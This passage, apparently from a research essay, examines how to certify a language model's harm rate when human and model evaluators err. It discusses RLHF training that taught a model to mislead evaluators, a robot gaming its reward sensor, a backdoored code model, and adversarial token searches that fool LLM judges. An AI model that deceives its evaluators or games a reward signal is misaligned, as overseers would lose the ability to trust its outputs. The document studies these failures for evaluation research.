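a = g·s + (1 − g)·f.

The sample supplies a, but g, s and f are unknown. World A (g = 0.9, s = 1, f = 0) and World B (g = 0.81, s = 1, f = 9/19, or about 47%) both produce a 90% approval rate. So would a reference whose outputs are all good, if the evaluators were too strict (g = 1, s = 0.9), or one whose outputs are all harmful (g = 0, f = 0.9). Without other information, the harm rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Someone who knew s and f could solve for g, but learning s and f requires trusted labels.

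If people who know the field agree that these evaluators hardly ever reject a sound output, the share of outputs the evaluators reject is a lower limit on harm, so a 10% rejection rate means the reference is harmful at least 10% of the time. The evaluators can therefore show more easily that a reference is bad than that it is good. They can also certify a narrower claim, such as "at most 1.5% of outputs contain a harm that these readers would recognize". That claim may be all a developer needs for threats, slurs or code that won't run.

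### A theorem about corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of the two-world argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves among states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one. For a language model, a state can stand for an output and the observed reward for its score. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than someone who knew the true rewards could get. They showed that if the agent cannot rule out any set of true rewards or any pattern of corruption, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, whatever policy it follows.

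The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds. If it collects true reward G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in its mirror image. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is no less than half of M − m. Choosing the pair of worlds with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

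Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising. If corruption can take any form, scores have no connection with true value, and they take the theorem as a reason to state exactly what connection one is assuming. Assuming that errors are few is not enough. They describe worlds in which most states are good and at most two are corrupt, but an agent still ends up with nearly the worst possible regret because the state that looks best can be corrupt. This happens even to an agent that treats scores only as evidence about true reward. The assumption that scores are never off by more than a small ε fails in all their motivating examples, as it does for blind spots. Choosing at random among high-scoring states, as a quantilizer does, works better. It keeps average regret to about 0.06 per step if good states are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, but someone has to know that 0.1%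 limit.

They also found a solution, which they call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If the robot consults only the sensor, and only in the shower, it gets no evidence that the reading is wrong. With decoupled feedback, it can learn about showering from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. If at most q of the places from which the robot can observe are corrupt, it can learn the true reward of every state as long as each state is observable either from a place known not to be corrupt or from more than 2q places. In the second case, a majority vote must be right because at most q observations are wrong and more than q are correct.

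The escape works when the fault lies in the observer's situation. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits faulty sensors, and that misjudgments by human supervisors probably need a different analysis. A reviewer who doesn't know to test files of a certain length will approve the buggy patch in any situation, and so will a hundred colleagues with the same training. Each added colleague is another corrupt observer, so the vote goes the wrong way by a larger margin. The other condition, a place known to be safe, is more promising. For a language model, this means having a trusted label.

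### Error that selection creates

Training can make an accurate evaluator misleading because it selects outputs for their scores. Nobody selected the reference's outputs that way, so there is good reason to doubt the inference, made in the case for circularity, that the evaluators' poor record in training is a sign that they also misjudge the reference.

Suppose that true value and evaluator error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the error averages zero. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the reference's true value, so a large enough sample can certify that value without any other source of information. Now draw 100 outputs from the reference and keep the one with the highest score. On average, its score is about 3.5 points above the mean, and half of that, about 1.8 points, is evaluator error, even though the evaluator's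 average error on the reference is zero. A developer who looked only at winners would wrongly conclude that the evaluator can't be trusted with the reference. A certificate depends on the evaluator's record on the reference itself, which is also where Laidlaw and colleagues define their correlation.

An early experiment supports this view. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained language models on an imperfect reward. According to Kwa and colleagues, true performance began to fall only when the models diverged too far from the reference. Near the reference, the reward was accurate enough to improve performance.

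Model judges also approve far more wrong answers when someone has searched for ones that fool them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifiers, reports that a model grading answers to mathematics problems approved 33.6% of the wrong ones. In other work, Llama-3-70B approved, on average, 80.6% of answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. When attackers used each judge's output probabilities to search for misleading tokens, false positive rates passed 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A reference that was not trained against the judge would rarely produce such strings, but a judge that approves a third of ordinary wrong answers is still a poor basis for a certificate.

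### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The gold label, the verdict the study treats as correct, came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

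Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions. They could read the passage while judging and had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output.

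The references were two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate answers with arguments and the other to imitate correct programs. For question answering, the team then trained with two different reward models, one specific to the task and one built from general preferences on a public comparison site. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

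| Task and reward | False positive rate, before and after | Share of wrong verdicts, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly error. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. On programs, they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's work than the reference's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the reference's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

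The team also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, on a model trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. But a similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

Optimization raised the evaluators' error rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, so a developer who judged them by their record on the trained model would underestimate their accuracy on the reference. But even before that training, they approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs in the comparison. On the two-answer questions, they were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The false positive rates come only from problems that both models got wrong. Those are probably harder than average, so the rates over all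 wrong outputs may be lower.

The growth in error is the less secure of the two findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that the answer was missing from 86–88% of examples. The reward models never saw the passage. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but could not teach it to answer correctly. The code also cut off part of the text in about a third of the programming problems. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study.

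In a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team answered that truncation is common in popular training software. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. Some real evaluations are like this, but not all, so the experiment shows what training does when the reward can't reflect correctness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides other evidence that optimization increases misleading output. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading use of true statements all became more common in a marketplace test.

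The faulty training came later, so it didn't cause the high error rates on the reference. Those rates do depend on the reference, though, and Chandna and colleagues found a defect there too. The published supervised model answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its makers hadn't known. Because it argued for B almost regardless of the passage, the error rates show how often hurried readers accept a fluent argument for an arbitrary answer, and a better reference might make different mistakes. Grading outputs one at a time can miss a defect like this, which a count of the answers would have exposed at once.

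### Measurements on ordinary outputs

Since 2025, several teams have measured evaluators on outputs that nobody had optimized against them. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stronger tests and a review of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models reviewed the patches at low, medium or high effort, and could read the code and run their own tests. Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the customer-service conversations by hand.

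Two other studies found judges that tended to reject more. *D3-Gym* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts on 52 outputs from data-analysis tasks with one human annotator's verdicts. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that 19 models wrote to check AI agents' work, on cases that included deliberate attacks.

| Study | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: programming feedback | typically over 75% | mostly under 4% |
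| Im: customer service | about 92% | about 3% |
| Shen and colleagues: code patches | 45–78% | 6–20% |
| *Checking the Checkers*: mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| *VerifierBench*: agents' work | 4–21% | 30–79% |
| *D3-Gym*: data analysis | none of about 21 | 13% |

Some evaluators are therefore accurate on ordinary outputs and others are very poor, and a developer can't tell from the approval rate which kind they have. The direction of the error also varies, so a developer can't assume that model judges are always too lenient. In *VerifierBench*, judges rejected so much good work that their rejections don't give a lower limit on harm.

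Several of the worst figures probably overstate the problem. Every patch in Shen and colleagues' sample had already passed one set of tests, so the obviously broken ones had been filtered out. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may also require something the original request didn't, which would make some of the approvals correct. Im's main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is old by late-2026 standards. In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent had changed records against company policy, for example by canceling a non-cancelable booking. The small judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on how much of the conversation it saw, and the strongest judge passed six. When given the policy document, the strongest judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

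The best result is also uncertain, because the *D3-Gym* sample had only about 21 bad outputs. A judge that approved none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence. The judge was also compared with only one person, an author of the paper, so a flaw that both overlooked would count as agreement. Human labels are uncertain in other ways too. Im and the second annotator disagreed on at least one question for 62 of the 120 conversations, most often about whether the agent had followed the policy. They settled their differences in a meeting, but no automatic evaluator did better on the policy question than answering "compliant" every time.

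A judge can also come close to the right average by accident. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would reject 5.6% of everything, not far from the true 7.5%, but two thirds of what it rejected would be valid. The invalid feedback it approved would also make up 5.6% of the total. A developer who checked only the average would find the small error reassuring, yet a ratio cap of 5 would let the undetected part grow to 28%.

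More effort from the same evaluator helps up to a point. When Shen and colleagues raised Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort, it caught 11 more of the 55 wrong patches. High effort cost 27% more than medium and caught only one more, so Opus still approved 25 wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as with the benchmark's Django patches, medium-effort review raises the share of correct patches from 83% of all incoming patches to 91% of those Opus approves. That improvement is useful in a workflow, but it falls far short of certifying that bad patches are rare.

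### Flaws that ordinary text already contains

The argument from selection also assumes that the most serious errors appear only when training searches for them. Ordinary human writing contains many errors that readers let through, and a reference that imitates such writing well will reproduce some of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker that reported an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2%, which suggests that the average paper contains nearly four real mistakes that peer reviewers missed or let stand. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. Code review has the same difficulty. In a survey by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of 201 developers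 found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code from AI agents, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with such code.

Some of these misses come from haste or from asking the wrong question, rather than from blind spots. *FLAWS* reports that GPT-4 and similar models did badly when asked to review a paper as a whole, and better when asked specifically to find errors. In a *ProReviewer* (2026) test on 115 papers with one planted error each, the best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In some of the failures, it had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. The same evaluators can make fewer such misses if they are given more time, clearer instructions or a second reading.

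The evaluators can all miss other flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and seven escaped every system. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there. A medical answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction has the same kind of flaw, and a model can produce one without being trained against an evaluator. Shen and colleagues found another case by chance, after wrongly dropping three patches from their sample. They later had all three models review these patches at every level of effort. Two of the patches were wrong by the corrected labels, but the models approved those two in all 18 reviews.

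The reply therefore weakens step 4 of the circularity argument without refuting it. Evaluators can be much more reliable on the reference than their record in training suggests, and this is enough when their errors are random. But a reference that wasn't selected for their approval can still have flaws they don't recognize. Most references are also partly selected for it, because developers fine-tune them on examples that evaluators approved.

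## Paying for trusted labels

A reviewer with ten minutes for a patch will miss a bug that appears only at certain file lengths. Two engineers with a whole day can run the same patch on files of every length up to several buffers long, and will probably find the bug. A company couldn't spend that long on every patch a model writes during training, but it could on a sample of the reference's patches. The engineers' verdicts on the sample can serve as trusted labels, so step 4 of the circularity argument no longer holds.

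### Why not train on them?

The usual reason for having engineers certify the reference, rather than supply the reward themselves, is that certification needs only a fixed number of labels on a fixed distribution of outputs. Training needs scores from start to finish, and it pushes the policy toward outputs that are mistakenly scored too highly. If the engineers could supply the reward, training would not use a distrusted proxy, and nobody would need a certificate.

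Suppose a trusted label takes an hour, and training produces 500 outputs at each of 1,000 steps. Labeling every output would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. The 200 labels that support a bound of 1.5% would take five weeks. Even ordinary human judgments cost too much to collect at every step. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this is why a well-known study of over-optimization used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

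The saving is smaller if the developer trains a reward model on trusted labels instead of asking the engineers to score every output. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, and a strict certificate can take that many labels. A developer with enough labels for the certificate could therefore train a better reward model with them. But that model would still have to extrapolate, and training a policy against it will lead to outputs that it scores wrongly. The developer would still want to keep the policy near a reference and need to know how good that reference is.

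The stronger part of the answer is that measurement doesn't search for errors. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about tests for models with unintended goals, gives an analogy. Someone who asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French, and stops at the first who can, will probably find a French speaker. Someone who puts up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will get an answer from whoever walks past first, because that person can look it up with ChatGPT.

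The same happens with the engineers' mistakes. Suppose they wrongly approve a kind of harmful patch that makes up one in 1,000 of the reference's outputs. Their labels then understate the reference's harm rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but using those labels as a reward lets training raise the share of such patches until the model writes little else. The mistake also affects the certificate, because the distance bound multiplies it. Under a ratio cap of 100, the missed 0.1% can become at most 10%. Trusted labels therefore have to be accurate to within the tolerated harm rate divided by the cap.

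Holding labels back for measurement also requires the developer to be willing to discard a reference that fails. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that this option is much less appealing when the budget allows at most one discarded training run. If the developer keeps trying new references until one passes, selection again makes a lucky pass more likely. With 20 candidates that are all slightly too harmful, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. For a zero-failure test with 20 candidates, this only doubles the number of labels per candidate, but each candidate needs its own labels.

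### How many labels a certificate takes

If a share p of the reference's outputs is harmful, the chance that n random outputs include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The number of labels needed is therefore

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Certifying a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels. At an hour each, that is about 17 years of full-time work, which a large company could afford but a small one could not. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes 3 million labels, six times as many as the imagined training run needed, so certification takes fewer labels than training only when the standard is moderate.

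These figures assume that no harmful output turns up. A plan that allows for one needs about 47,000 labels, and a plan that allows for two needs about 63,000. The developer has to choose the plan before seeing any results, because extending the sample after each failure gives a bad reference extra chances to pass. A reference that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true harm rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of producing no failures in 30,000 labels. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

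The number of labels a developer must pay for depends on the choice of distance bound. To certify that at most 1% of the optimized policy's outputs are harmful under a ratio cap of 100, a developer must show that the reference policy's rate is below 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 labels. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats instead, the rate must be below about 1.7 in ten million, which takes about 18 million labels. A developer who wants a separate certificate for questions about drug doses has to pay again for labels on those questions.

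### Correcting cheap verdicts

Since a model can judge a million outputs for less than an engineer charges for a few hundred, many statisticians have looked for ways to combine the two. The oldest method uses the trusted labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Once the true positive rate s (the share of good outputs the judge approves) and the false positive rate f are known, the approval-rate equation a = g·s + (1 − g)·f gives the share of good outputs, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

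g = (a − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Suppose a judge approves 60% of the reference's outputs, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 41%. Then g = 0.19/0.34, so 56% of the outputs are good. If the false positive rate is really 50%, g = 0.10/0.25, or 40%. A 9-point error in the false positive rate therefore causes a 16-point error in the estimate of g.

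Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how uncertain the corrected figure is. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the variance is approximately

[(1 − g)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + g² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs with trusted labels. With 100 of each, the example gives a 95% margin of about 19 points either way. Had the developer ignored the judge and simply counted good outputs in a random sample of 200, the margin would have been 7 points. The correction removed the judge's bias, but dividing by the small number s − f magnified the uncertainty about its error rates.

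If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that it must be at least 85% accurate for the correction to beat counting, even in the most favorable case, where half the outputs are good. If 99% of outputs are good, it must be 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

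A judge's false alarms matter most when the rate being measured is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether criticisms from different reviewers were similar. The judge recognized 87.1% of similar pairs and wrongly called 3.2% of the others similar. With those error rates, a measured rate of 20% is almost exactly right, but a measured rate of 5% implies a true rate of about 2%, because most of the detections are false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 outputs were harmful, a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless outputs would produce about 300 false alarms for each real harm.

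The formula's one advantage is that the labeled outputs need not have the same mix of good and bad as the reference's. A developer can collect labels wherever bad outputs are easy to find, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates there. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that condition on multiple-choice exam questions and found that it can fail badly. For biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing one model's error rates for both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training changed the evaluators' false positive rates, so labels collected on the optimized policy would be a poor guide to the reference.

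### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method measures the judge's average error directly, without splitting it into two rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that it gives valid confidence intervals however poor the judge is, provided that the labeled outputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the rest and played no part in training the judge. To estimate the reference's average true value, a developer would:

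1. draw a large sample of N outputs and average the judge's scores, U;
2. draw a separate small sample of n outputs, and collect both the judge's score and a trusted label, V, for each;
3. average U − V over the small sample, which estimates the judge's average error E[X] (Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the rectifier);
4. subtract the average error from the average score.

The 95% margin is

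1.96 · √(variance of (U − V)/n + variance of U/N).

In the code reviewer example, a tenth of the patches have a hidden bug and score 6 points too high. Suppose the reviewer's scores over 40,000 patches average 8.0, with a standard deviation of 2, and the engineers label another 400. They find the bug in about 40, so the average error is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 7.4. The margin is 0.18 points. The engineers' labels alone would have given a margin of 0.26, and they would have needed nearly 500 more labels to reach 0.18.

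When the judge is very inaccurate, U − V varies more than V, and the method does worse than labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, chosen from the data, that falls toward zero as the scores become less informative. With the best weight and plentiful scores, the method saves about a fraction ρ² of the trusted labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted labels. In the Rogan–Gladen example, ρ² is only 0.12, so the 200 labels would give a margin of 6.5 points instead of 7.

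Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, tested the method on translation systems by treating a full set of human scores as the truth and hiding most of it. They compared pairs of systems using 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 scored only by an automatic metric. Nominal 95% intervals built from the language-model judge GEMBA alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals with the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. With very small labeled samples, however, the standard version of the test gave too many false positives because the correlation and the weight were poorly estimated.

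### Why the savings are small for good references

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on any correction of this kind. Their proof covers yes-or-no scores, trusted labels on a uniformly random sample, and estimators that are unbiased whatever the judge's error rates. No such estimator can make a trusted label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels without the judge. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so even unlimited verdicts from the judge save at most half the labels.

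To see where the limit comes from, suppose 10% of the reference's outputs are bad and the judge agrees with the trusted labels 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. At best, it rejects every bad output and an equal number of good ones, so half the outputs it rejects are good. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each trusted label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If some of the mistakes are approvals of bad outputs instead, the correlation is lower.

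Measured savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the effective number of labels for some models but didn't fully double it for any. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. All these models are old, but replacing both the judge and the evaluated model with better ones doesn't remove the limit, because it depends on how the two compare.

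The condition fits tasks where judging the work is about as hard as doing it, such as answering exam questions. The limit is looser where judging is easier. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem for prediction-powered inference, which allows a factor of 20 if the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model.

For certifying rare harms, though, the condition is nearly always met. If 99.99% of the reference's outputs are harmless, a judge avoids the limit only if it agrees with the trusted labels more than 99.99% of the time. A judge that catches every harmful output but wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones has a ρ² of about 0.01, so it would save about 1% of the labels. A given judge saves a smaller share of the labels as harmful outputs become rarer.

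The developer can't get round this by sending the engineers only the outputs the judge rejects. That would cut their work from 30,000 outputs to about 300, but it assumes the judge catches everything, and any harm in the judge's blind spot is among the 29,700 outputs it approved. Dorner and colleagues mention methods that divide outputs into groups and sample some more heavily, but in their experiments these rarely exceeded the factor of two when compared with similarly divided samples that used no judge.

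### Knowing or bounding the judge's error rates

Dorner's limit applies to estimators that assume nothing about the judge. If someone already knew the judge's error rates, a small number of labels would be much more useful. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for certificates. Its test turns a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then tightens the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

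Suppose a developer wants to certify a failure rate below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs. If 25 of the 100 labeled outputs are failures, Feng and colleagues' formula requires a flag rate below about 25%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 19%. Human labels alone would require an estimate below 18%, so the judge barely helps. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, an estimate below 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". They found that prediction-powered methods usually did better than their own test but didn't close the gap either.

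Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to recover part of the gap by assuming only bounds on the error rates. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, chooses the failure rate and two judge error rates that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within their bounds. With few labels, the bounds keep the estimate from reaching implausible values.

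The method computes the bounds from the trusted labels, as intervals that have a 75% probability of containing each rate. For instance, if the judge caught 20 of 25 labeled failures, the search would consider only catch rates between about 69% and 87%. The method therefore uses the same labels more cautiously, without adding outside knowledge of the judge. This caution introduces a small bias.

On a dataset of toxic comments, the method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference. It did about as well on SafeRLHF, where the task was to estimate how often the small model Alpaca-7B wrote something unsafe. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, and set separate bounds for each group, lowered the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarcest. These gains would usefully reduce labeling costs, but they fall far short of cutting the number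 of labels needed from 30,000 to 300.

Knowing the error rates from an outside source would help far more. The table again uses the judge with a 60% approval rate, and assumes 200 trusted labels and 20,000 verdicts.

| How the developer estimates the share of good outputs | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on the 200 labels | ±19 points |
| Trusted labels alone | ±7 points |
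| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±6.5 points |
| Error rates known exactly in advance | ±2 points |

The last row is also the most dangerous. If the developer believes the false positive rate is 41% when it is really 50%, the estimate will be wrong by many times the stated margin. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues proved that the bias from wrong rates persists however much data is collected. When failures are rare, most of this bias comes from mistakes about how often the judge rejects good outputs. At a failure rate of 1%, such a mistake biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal mistake about how often the judge catches failures.

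Error rates borrowed from another judge or another task are therefore risky, but a few labels can test whether they fit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) recommends testing any assumption about a judge's bias this way. Among fifteen judges, a preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent from leading ones, so no single correction would have suited them all. The test itself is expensive when harms are rare, because measuring how often a judge catches harmful outputs requires a sample of them. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a developer would have to label half a million random outputs to find 50.

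### When the trusted labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the trusted label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. Their Chatbot Arena test took the votes of the site's users as the truth, though these users are the kind of evaluators whose judgments make developers distrust a reward. The test shows that the correction makes a model's verdicts match people's on average, but it can't show that either matches true value. Feng and colleagues warn that their certificate holds relative to the human labels, including any biases in them.

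Experts disagree even after careful preparation. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts judge AI-written answers about the news by standards that senior experts had helped write. The paper reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 and 0.69 between two experts on two measures of source quality, and 0.72 among experts on neutrality.

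If the two possible verdicts were equally common, an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the experts disagreed on about 14% of answers. One expert must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least 7%, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were failures, the same alpha would mean about 55 disputed outputs, more than half the number of failures.

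Forum AI sends disputed items to a senior expert. When reasonable people disagree fundamentally, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. A vote produces a label that everyone can use, but on a question of neutrality that label may not reflect a fact. A developer can still certify that "at most 2% of answers break these published standards, as this panel applies them". This claim is clear, but narrower than a bound on true value.

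The effect of an expert's errors depends on their kind. Suppose the engineers miss half of all harmful outputs at random. Finding none in 30,000 then certifies a harm rate below 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which is a modest loss. False alarms are also manageable. If the engineers wrongly reject one harmless output in 1,000, they will reject about 30 of the 30,000, and a second team can spend a week on each. But nobody will spend a week on each of the other 29,970. Rechecking rejections and disputes therefore corrects many errors that make the reference look worse than it is, but misses the harmful outputs that everyone approved.

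A blind spot is most harmful when the engineers share it with the cheap evaluator, because it makes the estimate look more precise. In the code reviewer example, suppose the engineers also don't think to test files of the critical length. Their labels now match the reviewer's scores on all 400 patches, so the measured error has a mean and variance of zero. Prediction-powered inference then gives an average true value of 8.0, with a margin of 0.02 points, but the true average is still 7.4. When the engineers could see the bug, the estimate was correct and its margin was nine times as wide.

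Close agreement between a judge and the trusted labels may therefore mean either that the judge is accurate or that it makes the same mistakes as the experts. The second is a serious possibility when developers have trained the judge to imitate similar experts, as Forum AI does deliberately. The trusted evaluators have to differ from the cheap ones in a way that bears on the suspected flaw, such as having time to run a patch on thousands of files. A higher fee or a longer career doesn't guarantee that difference. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and experts get long practice with feedback. An engineer who never hears which patches later caused data loss gets no feedback on that kind of bug.

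A developer can test its trusted evaluators by planting known flaws in the outputs they review. If the evaluators catch all of 59 planted flaws, the developer can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws like those. The test is cheap because the developer doesn't have to pay evaluators to keep reviewing outputs until rare failures occur. But someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the test can't measure how often the evaluators miss kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

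## Comparing several judges without an answer key

A developer who can't afford trusted labels, or doubts them, can instead have several judges assess the same outputs and infer each judge's accuracy from how often they agree. If the inference is sound, step 4 of the circularity argument fails.

### Error rates when nobody knows the truth

The method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with mistakes in patient records when the true facts about the patient are unavailable. Its model gives each observer fixed error rates, such as the chance of recording "no" when the truth is "yes". The EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm starts with a guess at these rates and uses it to calculate how probable each possible truth is for each patient, giving reliable observers more weight. It then uses those probabilities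 to calculate new error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Accurate judges can still agree often under this assumption, because they are often right. It requires only that, among outputs that are actually bad, one judge's approval doesn't make another's more likely.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when such data contain enough information to find the error rates. Two yes/no tests on one group of people have four possible pairs of results, whose shares sum to one, so the data supply three numbers. There are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and a false positive and a false negative rate for each test. A second group supplies three more numbers. If the disease rate differs between the groups but the tests' error rates don't, the second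 group adds only one unknown, so six numbers can determine six unknowns.

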